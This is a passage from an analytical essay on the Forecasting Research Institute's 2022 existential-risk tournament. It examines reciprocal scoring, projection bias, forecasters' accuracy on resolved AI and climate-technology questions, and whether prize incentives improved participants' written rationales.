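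Clancy treats both findings, along with scant evidence on the two groups' track records, as reasons to trust the superforecasters. He argues that people who predict others well plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best. He suspects that the experts are too pessimistic, because pessimists are drawn to studying disasters and rarely get feedback that would correct them. But the comparison about asteroids divides people by how much they worry about AI, and the superforecasters and experts had the same median for extinction from natural causes. The asteroid comparison is therefore better evidence of bias among worried participants, whatever their background, than of bias among experts.

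He wanted to know whether speeding up science does more good than harm, given that new biological knowledge could help someone cause a catastrophe. Using risks derived from the experts' forecasts, he finds that faster science is harmful if the long-term future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the world's present wellbeing. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the threshold is 20,000 to 100,000 years. He gives the superforecasters about a three in four chance of being right, so how we interpret intersubjective accuracy has some bearing on whether funders should worry about paying for faster research.

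### Predicting others from one's own opinion

*Projection* is predicting other people's views partly from one's own. It could make people with low estimates look skilled even if they understand nobody. Suppose the superforecasters' median for some risk is 0.4%. Omar believes 0.5% and Lena believes 10%. Each predicts the geometric midpoint between their own belief and the median, which is the square root of the two multiplied together:

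- Omar predicts √(0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.45%.
- Lena predicts √(10 × 0.4) = 2%.

Omar's prediction is almost exactly right and Lena's is five times too high. Yet both project their own views onto superforecasters to the same degree, and neither understands superforecasters better than the other. Omar scores better because he happens to agree with them.

We can write this more generally as

prediction = *m* × (*b*/*m*)^*w*

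where *m* is the median, *b* is the person's own belief and *w* is the weight she gives it. If *w* is 0, she predicts the median perfectly. If *w* is 1, she assumes that everyone agrees with her. Omar and Lena both have a *w* of one half. If Lena cut hers to one fifth, she would predict 0.76%. She would then be much better than Omar at setting her own opinion aside, but the scoring would still put her behind him.

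A little projection is reasonable, since a person's own view is some evidence of what similar people think. If Lena were a superforecaster with 12 teammates whose forecasts had a geometric average of 0.4%, she could count her own forecast as one of 13 and predict 0.51%. But how much projection is reasonable depends on how much she has seen of the group. An expert who has never met a superforecaster has less information about what superforecasters think, and her own opinion is weaker evidence of it.

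Projection also hurts the scores of people with high estimates more if the scoring uses differences in percentage points. Suppose a third person, Ines, believes 0.016%, which is 25 times below the median, just as Lena's belief is 25 times above it. With a *w* of one half, Ines predicts 0.08%, which is five times too low. Lena misses by 1.6 percentage points and Ines by only 0.32, so Lena's squared error is 25 times as large. Under such a rule, if everyone projected equally, people with lower estimates would tend to score as more accurate, even if opinions were spread evenly around the median in ratio terms.

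Strong proponents of AI risk overestimated others' forecasts, as we would expect if they were projecting. The evidence for projection would be more convincing if people with very low estimates also underestimated others' forecasts, as Ines does.

In 2022, though, participants had to predict two medians, so projection is a less complete explanation. Suppose four people hold the beliefs in Clancy's table, and each gives their own belief half the weight when predicting either group's median. The actual medians are 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts.

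| Own belief | Prediction for superforecasters | Prediction for experts | Total error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (most accurate superforecasters) | 0.6% | 1.5% | 4.8 |
| 7% (least accurate superforecasters) | 2.6% | 6.5% | 2.1 |
| 1.1% (most accurate experts) | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.5 |
| 32% (least accurate experts) | 5.7% | 13.9% | 12.5 |

Projection correctly predicts which of the two experts scores better, since an expert who believes 32% will overshoot both medians badly. But it gets the order of the two superforecasters wrong. The one who believes 7% should score better, because her view is so close to the experts' median, but in the tournament superforecasters like her scored worst. Measuring the errors as ratios doesn't change this.

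Projection could still explain the superforecasters' results if they projected mainly when predicting each other. A superforecaster who believed 0.4% would have known that the experts were more worried, and could have estimated the experts' median from what they wrote while using her own opinion to predict other superforecasters. If we count only the predictions for superforecasters, the person at 0.4% misses by about 0.4 points and the person at 7% by about 1.6, which is again the right order.

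The comparisons that Clancy and Hadshar report don't rule this out. Both use a score that combines the two predictions, and neither adjusts for how close a person's own belief was to the medians. Hadshar is cautious about the result for a different reason: nobody yet knows whether reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy over long periods.

If understanding other people's arguments had made participants less worried, their estimates should have fallen as they learned more about each other. But according to the announcement, few people changed their minds, even among the most active, so most of those who ended with low estimates must have started with them. They may already have been careful thinkers, which would support Clancy's argument, or they may have started close to the majority of superforecasters.

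### The Unjournal evaluations

The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released two evaluations of FRI's 2023 report: *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (29 July 2024) and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (1 August 2024). *Deep Analysis*, which The Unjournal asked Claude to produce, lists four statistical criticisms: the confidence intervals did not properly capture the uncertainty, FRI did not estimate dependence, it did not perform statistical inference, and its methods of combining forecasts were inappropriate. It is unclear from this second-hand list which results the evaluators had in mind, but all four criticisms matter for the link between accuracy and low estimates.

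FRI calculated its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, or resampling the participants at random many times to see how much the median changed. A commenter on the announcement thought the intervals for total extinction risk looked narrow, with upper limits only two to five times the lower ones. Another replied that the intervals show uncertainty about a group's median and leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty. Such an interval can be narrow because many people gave similar answers, even if they were all guessing.

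The simplest form of bootstrapping treats participants as independent, but if several of the 16 top-scoring superforecasters were teammates, the group provides less evidence than 16 strangers would.

The lack of formal inference matters most for the experts, since the top fifth on AI contained only five people. Their median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100 means that at least three of them gave that figure or less. If seven of the 29 AI experts did so, five experts picked at random would have a median that low about 7% of the time. The actual number could be higher or lower than seven, so this doesn't show that the result was luck, but it does show how much the median can depend on three people. The other rows of Hadshar's table add little reassurance, because they describe almost the same people answering closely related questions.

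Because predictions were scored against the group's median, a participant could have a fair idea of the range of opinion in a group and still get a poor score. Suppose 87 superforecasters put some risk at 0.0001% and one puts it at 10%. The median is 0.0001%, but the mean is about 0.11%, more than 1,000 times higher. A participant who had argued for weeks with the one worried superforecaster might predict something near the mean.

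The evaluators also asked whether FRI had paid enough attention to bias from people dropping out, which could affect the accuracy scores. Someone who left after the first stage had seen none of the other participants' forecasts. If worried experts were especially likely to leave, and FRI scored their early predictions alongside those of people who stayed for months, worried experts would look worse at predicting others' forecasts merely because they had seen fewer of them.

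According to Claude's comparison, the journal version kept the same statistical approach, using medians and bootstrapped intervals, and added no analysis of dropouts. The Unjournal acknowledges that the evaluators or Claude may have been wrong, or that the changes may not have been warranted.

Other researchers could test for projection. The Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib* contains the tournament's anonymised forecasts and the code for reproducing the 2023 report. The data should include participants' predictions of others' forecasts, since that report includes the comparison by accuracy. Researchers could score the predictions for superforecasters and experts separately, then estimate how closely each person's predictions followed their own beliefs across many questions. If people who projected less also gave lower estimates, that would support Clancy's interpretation. Researchers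 could also measure accuracy using only the long-run questions unrelated to disasters, on which a pessimist about extinction has no particular reason to be far from the median.

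## Whether skill at predicting people goes with accuracy about events

Predicting a group's forecasts is a good substitute for predicting events only if the group's own forecasts are accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute used them to check how accurate the superforecasters and experts had been.

### The first 38 outcomes

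These questions were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. FRI compared accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Experts answering questions in their own fields did almost exactly as well as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

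Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Anyone who expects more of the same does well on such questions, so scores on them reveal little about who would foresee a sharp break with the past, such as a global catastrophe.

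The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than their individual forecasts, so someone who always matched the median would have been at about the 84th percentile of accuracy. This is encouraging for reciprocal scoring, which asks people to predict a median. But even the medians didn't beat the formula that extended current trends, and there was only weak evidence that they beat the one that assumed no change.

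### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

The groups were about equally accurate overall, but the results differed greatly between subjects. Three of the AI questions concerned scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

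| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four outcomes weren't independent, since they all depended on how quickly the same kind of AI system improved. If they had been independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the results would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to one. If olympiad gold, the least expected outcome, more or less guaranteed the other three, the results would favour the experts by only about four to one.

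Other AI forecasts have had similar errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated progress, and the actual scores were at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares other forecasts with the 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

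On climate technology, by contrast, the tournament's participants overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

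In all six cases, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters. That made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, which may partly explain why the two groups did equally well overall. If so, neither group is the right one to predict on every subject, and organisers would need to know in advance which group to trust on each question.

### Paying people to match a median that is too low

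Suppose FRI had paid people to match the superforecasters on the four AI questions. The next table shows how four sets of answers would have scored under that scheme and against the outcomes. Lower is better in both columns.

| Answers to the four questions | Average squared gap from the superforecasters | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The superforecasters' own | 0 | 0.82 |
| Half of each superforecaster figure | 0.003 | 0.91 |
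| The experts' | 0.026 | 0.58 |
| 50% every time | 0.166 | 0.25 |

The order in the first column is almost the reverse of the order in the second. Someone even more sceptical about AI than the superforecasters would have earned more than someone who gave the experts' answers. Someone who reported 50% on every question would have earned the least, despite having by far the best Brier score.

This comparison is a little unfair, because the outcomes of all four questions surprised the forecasters. On questions where AI progress disappointed, an answer of 50% would have looked bad. The tournament also scored its short-run questions against outcomes, so nobody lost money this way. But on its long-run AI questions, it rewarded people for predicting these same two groups' forecasts, even if both groups also underestimated long-run AI progress.

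But underestimating the speed of AI progress isn't the same as underestimating its danger. In the survey after the tournament, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 only to 1%. According to Hadshar, the same assumption raised the experts' median from 2% to 6%. So correcting even a complete error about timing would have left the superforecasters at a sixth of the experts' figure. For extinction by 2200, on the same assumption, the superforecasters gave 3% and the experts 7%. The benchmark results are therefore a reason to think that the superforecasters' 0.38% was too low, but they only weakly support the experts' 3%.

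### Short-run accuracy and views on extinction

FRI had hoped to use the short-run questions to find out whose long-run forecasts to trust. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Participants who predicted other people's forecasts well, on the other hand, gave lower estimates of every risk. This may be because they were better forecasters in general and better forecasters see less danger. If so, people who did well on the short-run questions should also give lower estimates. Suppose that skill at predicting others correlated at 0.6 with short-run accuracy and at 0.4 with giving low estimates. If general forecasting skill were all that connected these three things, short-run accuracy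 would correlate at about 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 with low estimates. Among 100 people, chance alone would produce a correlation that far from zero less than 2% of the time.

The absence of such a correlation doesn't prove that predicting others is unrelated to accuracy. Mathematically, the first two correlations can both exist while the third is zero. But then the best predictors' low estimates would have to come from something other than the skill that the short-run questions measure. For example, these predictors might have been close to the majority's opinion to begin with, or they might have a skill that matters only over long periods, though nobody has shown that such a skill exists.

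Comparing participants' reciprocal scores with their accuracy on the 38 questions would be the direct test, but FRI's summary of its findings doesn't report such a comparison. Hadshar wrote in 2023 that there was evidence of a link between reciprocal scores and short-range accuracy. The best evidence for such a link comes from other tournaments and experiments.

### Closeness to the crowd in other tournaments

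*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 ways of identifying good forecasters and tests many of them on the same data from 515 people in the Good Judgment Project, the geopolitical tournament in which Tetlock and colleagues first identified superforecasters. Half of the questions resolved within 81 days. The paper randomly splits each person's questions into two halves and checks whether a measure taken from one half predicts accuracy on the other.

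Their main intersubjective measure was the proxy score, or closeness to the crowd's combined forecast. The table compares it with some of the others.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Closeness to the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Revising forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Tests of fluid intelligence | 0.27 |
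| Having an advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself an expert | 0.00 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.60 means that, of two random forecasters, the one closer to the crowd will be more accurate about 70% of the time. The one with the better past accuracy would be more accurate about 77% of the time. Closeness to the crowd is therefore nearly as informative as past accuracy, and organisers can measure it before any outcomes are known.

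The earlier studies in the review had similar results. Witkowski and co-authors (2017) found that in about 65% of pairs, the forecaster with the better proxy score on 30 questions was more accurate on other questions. Kurvers and co-authors (2019) turned forecasts into yes-or-no answers and measured how often each person agreed with everyone else. The rank correlations between agreement and accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.84 across four datasets. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because agreement and accuracy were measured on the same questions.

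In *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023), 175 people forecast 11 events in politics, economics and public health. Everyone forecast each event five times, three weeks apart, so no one could gain an advantage by waiting for more news. The correlation between proxy scores and accuracy was 0.66 on the same questions and 0.44 on different ones. The scores were slightly better at identifying bad forecasters than good ones.

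A single outcome can be a poor guide to who forecast well. Suppose an event really has a 30% chance, and Ann says 30% while Ben says 10%. The event fails to happen seven times out of ten, and each time Ben gets the better Brier score, 0.01 against Ann's 0.09. But if the crowd says 28%, Ann is closer to the crowd whether or not the event happens. For this reason, a crowd's forecast can be a more reliable standard than a single outcome, and *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* uses simulations to show when it is. In its experiment with 894 participants, intersubjective measures also captured forecasting ability more efficiently than scores based on outcomes.

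But if the crowd says 8%, Ben always wins. Adding more questions helps only if the crowd's errors cancel out, as they may in a tournament that covers elections, wars and prices. The crowd's errors on the four AI benchmark and olympiad questions all went in the same direction. Atanasov and Himmelstein caution that these measures may be poor at finding accurate forecasters with unusual views.

### Measuring predictions of other people directly

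Unlike these proxy scores, the 2022 tournament's reciprocal scores didn't depend on a participant's own forecast. A participant who put the risk of extinction from AI at 10% but correctly predicted that superforecasters would say about 0.4% would have a terrible proxy score and an excellent reciprocal score. We therefore can't infer from the correlation of 0.60 how useful her reciprocal score is. Atanasov and Himmelstein couldn't test reciprocal scoring, because the Good Judgment Project hadn't asked people to predict each other's forecasts.

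In a newer study, Himmelstein and colleagues found that predictions of what others believe can also be used to evaluate forecasters, in a way that gives people no reason to misreport. *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters* (Helmer, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is the newer study closest to the tournament's design. Participants made a forecast, predicted what an average forecaster and a superforecaster would say, and could then revise their own answer. People who predicted others more accurately also made much better forecasts themselves.

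Helmer and colleagues also found some evidence that predicting others' answers improved people's own. Imagining how someone else would answer can give a person a second estimate, based on different considerations, to combine with her first. If this happened in the 2022 tournament, the prizes for predicting other people could have improved participants' own forecasts, even though those forecasts earned nothing.

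Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, studied judgements about facts instead of future events. They reanalysed answers from 89 people to 50 statements such as "Chicago is the state capital of Illinois". Each person said whether the statement was true and estimated the average probability that others would give it. When their estimate was ten percentage points closer to the actual average, they were about eight percentage points less likely to be wrong about the statement.

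The link makes sense for this kind of question because someone who knows that the capital of Illinois is Springfield probably also knows that many people think it is Chicago, while someone who believes it is Chicago may not realise that anyone disagrees. Zhang and colleagues used this to combine answers by choosing the one whose supporters better predicted the crowd's average. This rule got two of the 50 statements wrong, while the majority got 24 wrong.

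This does not establish that the tournament's sceptics, who were better at predicting others, deserve more trust. The statistical analysis compared each person's answers with the same person's other answers, so it shows that people predict others better on the statements they get right, not that good predictors of people know more in general. The proof that the rule works also assumes a positive correlation between predicting others and being right. Nobody has established this correlation for extinction risk, where no participant has looked up the answer.

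### Whether the link survives over longer periods

In these forecasting studies, people usually made predictions only weeks or months ahead. The period from 2022 to 2100 is about 350 times as long as the median question in the Good Judgment Project. Atanasov and Himmelstein still expect intersubjective measures to be the most valuable kind in a public tournament on existential risk, mainly because accuracy data would arrive too late.

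Karger and colleagues predicted in their 2022 plan that intersubjective forecasts would lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones, but this remains untested. They projected the accuracy of both kinds as far as 2040 and expected it to decline but stay better than chance. They arbitrarily set a 10% improvement in accuracy over existing public forecasting sites as their first measure of success.

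The plan's prediction holds only if the forecasts of the group being predicted stay reasonably accurate over long periods. The AI questions are a bad sign, because the superforecasters' forecasts on them went badly wrong within three years.

Even ordinary forecasting accuracy is less consistent over longer periods. The correlation of 0.74 for past accuracy came from questions in the same seasons of the tournament. From one season to the next, it is only about 0.45, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein. But they also cite Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, in which people who gave realistic probabilities on short-term questions tended to do so on long-term ones too, with a correlation of 0.53. The long-term questions in that study concerned the following years rather than the rest of a century.

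The questions that resolve in 2030 will allow a first test, over eight years, of whether people with good reciprocal scores in 2022 made more accurate forecasts. Researchers could also check whether the link is weaker than it was for the 38 earlier questions. FRI plans to study how short-run accuracy relates to accuracy over five to eight years, and whether people who forecast accurately over that period hold different views on existential risk.

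One of those questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't.

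## Whether the incentives improved the rationales

In their 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues hoped to make forecasts more accurate and explanations more insightful. FRI can now check forecasts on 38 questions against what happened, but it has no comparable score for the explanations. The evidence about them is how much participants wrote, how their teammates voted, what readers thought of the discussions, and how far forecasts moved.

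### Votes, word counts and impressions

Five million words come to about 30,000 per participant. But FRI had promised to pay partly for engagement, so participants may have written a lot without writing carefully.

Teammates' votes are the closest thing to a measure of the rationales' quality. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants voted on which teammates had given the most useful comments and explanations, and that FRI paid cash prizes to those who did well. He didn't say which rationales won or what they had in common.

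Voters could interpret "useful" in different ways. A participant trying to predict the superforecasters' median might vote for a clear account of why superforecasters aren't worried about AI, even if she thinks they are wrong. The two rewards would then support each other, because the prize for predicting others would lead readers to value an honest explanation of a view they reject. But she might equally vote for whoever best expressed her own opinion. In the second stage, all her teammates came from her own group, so a winning explanation might not have impressed anyone outside it. After the teams merged, superforecasters probably had enough votes to decide most prizes by themselves. A team of 13 with the same mix as the people who finished the tournament would have had about eight superforecasters and five experts.

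Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had tried a more independent measure. Raters trained in the project's reasoning guidelines scored forecasters' most important comments on usefulness and on how well they applied the guidelines. The organisers warned forecasters that they might not see these scores until the end of the season, because nobody yet knew whether the ratings were valid.

Karger read the 2022 discussions as they happened, to make sure the platform was working. Some struck him as "incredibly high quality", while others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In some, an expert would cite Toby Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and they would make no further progress. In others, someone would point out a fact to a teammate who had overlooked it, and who would then revise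 a forecast. Karger says that FRI tried some quantitative analysis of the rationales, but that it is very hard to tell how common each kind of conversation was.

Some participants were less impressed. One wrote that only about a third of the group joined the discussion, and that one member thought human extinction impossible unless God decided to end the world. Another remembered forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. A third found that most of the best discussions came late in the tournament. Each had mainly seen their own team, and people with complaints may be more likely to comment.

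FRI planned to study the text more systematically. Morris, who set out the institute's research plans with its staff after the tournament, expected the short-run outcomes to show which types of argument go with accurate forecasts. FRI also planned to compare the quality of reasoning among optimists and pessimists. Those outcomes are now known, but FRI's summary of its 2025 follow-up covers the accuracy of forecasts and doesn't mention the quality of arguments. Even a thorough analysis of this kind would show only which arguments accompanied good forecasts, not whether the prizes had led anyone to write better arguments.

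### How far the forecasts moved

Karger calls the persuasion "largely a wash", but the median forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100 changed between the first stage and the end of the tournament.

| | First stage | End of the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

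The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger puts little weight on the change because it is statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent of each other, and news during those months could also have made experts less worried. Morris says the two sides disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. This surprised FRI, which had expected them to converge.

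The superforecasters' median moved down, away from the experts'. So the experts' rationales didn't persuade superforecasters on balance, though they may have persuaded some. If rationales narrowed the gap at all, they must have done so by making experts less worried.

Measuring changes in percentage points also makes experts look easier to persuade than they were. An argument strong enough to halve the odds of extinction would take an expert from 6% to 3.1%, a drop of 2.9 points. An equally strong argument in the other direction would take a superforecaster from 0.5% to 1%, a rise of only half a point. Even if both groups had read equally good arguments and responded equally well, the experts' forecasts would have moved by many more percentage points.

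### Good arguments that change few forecasts

Rationales can be good without changing anyone's forecast. Many of the experts had thought about these risks for years, so a familiar argument, however well stated, gave them no reason to revise. A reader may also find a strong argument and a strong reply to it on the same page and leave her forecast unchanged.

Sometimes an argument succeeds but affects only one step in the reader's reasoning. One superforecaster who was worried about AI recalled a sceptic who thought it a great mystery how a machine could understand cause and effect. After some suggested reading, the sceptic could imagine someone solving the problem, but he probably had other objections that they never discussed. Suppose he had thought that AI would have to overcome four obstacles to become dangerous, and that it had a 20% chance of overcoming each one. His estimate would be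 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Convincing him that the chance for one obstacle was 80% would raise his estimate only to 0.64%, which might not move the group's median at all.

FRI's reward for predicting others' forecasts also gave participants a use for rationales they didn't agree with. A participant who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% might first guess that superforecasters will say 2%. After reading their explanations, she could change her guess to 0.4% and earn more money while keeping her own forecast at 10%. If participants predicted the other camp's forecasts more accurately after the teams merged, that would be stronger evidence that the rationales were informative than a change in their own beliefs. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because they could have copied the figures from their new teammates' forecasts without reading the rationales.

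FRI paid participants for persuading others. On the long-run questions, however, a participant who found a rationale convincing would gain nothing by revising her own forecast, and would have to admit to her teammates that she had been wrong.

If participants had revised their forecasts, that wouldn't have proved that the rationales were good either. People also revise forecasts to fit in with a team or because they are tired of arguing.

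### Explanations for the stalemate

Karger and colleagues (2025) suggest that, as the risk of embarrassing feedback about their accuracy fell, participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought.

If distant feedback makes people closed-minded, they should have been more open-minded on questions that would resolve soon. The tournament is a poor test of this because the two groups agreed on many of the short-run questions from the start, which left little room for convergence. Karger saw very little on those questions. The convergence he found was on long-run questions about extinction caused by AI by 2050 and by 2100, and about total extinction.

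This explanation is also a problem for reciprocal scoring, which was meant to make up for the missing feedback by scoring people within months. If participants still felt safe to believe what they liked about 2100, scoring their predictions of others hadn't made them more careful about their own beliefs. The payment rules may be enough to explain that, since participants could lose money by misjudging other people but not by misjudging the risk.

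The tournament borrowed from the Delphi method, in which experts forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise, but its participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage. *Deep Analysis*, Claude's comparison of the two versions of the paper, quotes the 2025 article as saying that this "may have been a mistake", because people find it easier to change their minds when they haven't committed themselves in public. A username hides who someone is, but her teammates can still see that she argued for 10% last month and has since changed her mind.

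One participant offered more practical explanations. By the time superforecasters and experts met, this participant wrote, everyone had been working on the tournament for months, and the later stages didn't require forum activity, though the first team stage had. The same participant thought other causes mattered more, including biases that led experts to overrate the risks and superforecasters to underrate them, and wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. FRI may have encouraged those identities by having each group work separately before they met.

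Another participant engaged less than intended because the work was so demanding and their motivation kept fading. The superforecaster who had argued about cause and effect thought discussion reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. Discussion was also spread over 59 questions. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more, which left little time to find the source of any one disagreement. Comment threads made this harder because replies took a long time.

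Karger accepts much of this criticism. He told Rodriguez and Harris that he would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. But he points out that critics can always say participants should have spent more time, and he thinks the tournament got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any other study of these topics.

If fading effort was the main problem, the lack of persuasion is weak evidence about the quality of the rationales, because even a very good one can't persuade someone who doesn't read it. The fading effort does suggest that the prizes weren't enough to keep some people working hard for four months. They might have stopped even sooner without prizes, and at least one participant who stayed partly for the money implied as much.

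### What dropout does to the evidence

By the end, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts had left, which left 72 superforecasters and 39 experts.

With so many experts missing, it is hard to say how persuadable the original group was. Suppose that eight of the 39 experts who finished (about 20%) had substantially changed their minds. If none of the 41 who left would have done so, the figure for all 80 experts would be 10%. If all of them would have, it would be 61%. If 14 of the 72 superforecasters who finished had changed their minds, the same calculation would give a narrower range, from 16% to 35%.

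Dropout can also move a median without anyone changing their mind. Suppose five experts put a risk at 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, for a median of 6%. If the two most worried leave and the organisers drop their forecasts, the median falls to 3%, the same change as in the AI experts' median in 2022. According to the 2025 article, its relevant analyses keep the forecasts of people who left. This avoids the problem, but those forecasts stay at their early values and hold the final median close to where it started, so the experts who stayed could have changed their minds more than the median suggests.

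Karger calls dropout a big problem for measuring changes in belief. He worries less about the final medians because he thinks the people who left wouldn't have revised their forecasts much. He may be right, but those people submitted no later forecasts that could confirm it.

If the least interested people left first, the average quality of the rationales could have risen over the four months even if the prizes had no effect on anyone. Half of the original 80 experts also dropped out, so the superforecasters may never have read the best case that the full group could have made.

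### No group worked without the rewards

FRI asked all participants for their own forecasts and for their predictions of others, and it offered all of them the same kinds of reward. No group wrote rationales for a flat fee, and none worked with only one of the two incentives. The tournament therefore can't support any of the following claims:

- *Reciprocal scoring made the rationales more careful.* The same people might have written just as carefully for a fixed payment, since they had volunteered for four months of work on the subject.
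- *The prize for rationales made them more persuasive.* Nobody knows how persuasive they would have been without it.
- *The prizes failed, because few people changed their minds.* Even fewer might have done so otherwise.
- *Reciprocal scoring made people write what others wanted to hear.* Participants may write to please their teammates whether or not anyone pays them to predict a median.

Comparing the tournament with ordinary expert surveys can't show whether the incentives improved the rationales. Tournament participants wrote far more than survey respondents usually do, but they also had more time, more pay and teammates to argue with, and they had chosen to take part in something much more demanding. Comparing short-run with long-run questions, which FRI scored differently, can't show this either, because a question about AI spending in 2024 calls for a different kind of explanation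 from one about extinction by 2100, whatever the reward. The 2021 experiment on reciprocal scoring had a control group, but nobody in it wrote rationales.

### What FRI did next

After the tournament, FRI put more effort into organising arguments than into rewarding them. Morris describes a stricter kind of debate in which each side must show that it fully grasps the other's argument before each reply, for example by passing an ideological Turing test. Both sides also agree in advance on which short-run events would change their minds. Participants in such a debate have to explain the opposing view in words, whereas in 2022 they only had to predict the forecast it led to.

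FRI had already run a more structured debate on AI in April and May 2023, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. This was the 22-person study in which the forecasts of sceptics and concerned participants differed by a factor of 250. All 11 sceptics had taken part in the tournament. The study dealt with a single topic and added video calls, some with outside experts. According to Karger, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant about 30. The two sides still barely moved towards each other.

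So comment threads and too many questions can't fully explain the 2022 stalemate. But FRI had picked these people because they disagreed so strongly, which made agreement harder than it would have been for typical participants.

The debate did help to locate the disagreement, though a count of changed minds would not show this. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their dispute about this century was therefore about timing.

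The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) dropped long debates for a later study of nuclear risk. Karger says the tournament's dropout rate taught FRI not to bring people together for four months, and that initial forecasts were very valuable to collect because forecasts had hardly changed during the tournament. FRI planned instead to survey 100 experts, and perhaps survey them again later. This largely avoids dropout, but the experts no longer have a rival group to persuade. FRI has also set up expert panels, including one that repeatedly surveys AI specialists. It now tends to pay people directly for answering questions, and it sees forecasts as most useful alongside detailed research reports, ideally by a few experts who disagree with each other.

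These projects don't seem to have kept reciprocal scoring as a way of paying people. Karger's descriptions of the 2023 debate and the nuclear survey include no reward for predicting another group's forecasts. Morris, however, proposes bringing reciprocal scoring back for policy contests, in which two teams with strong records would each predict how the other ranks a set of measures for reducing risk. Karger suspects that people whose risk estimates differ tenfold may agree on many of the policies. If so, each team could predict the other's ranking well from its own preferences, and a high score would be weak evidence that it understood the other team's reasons.
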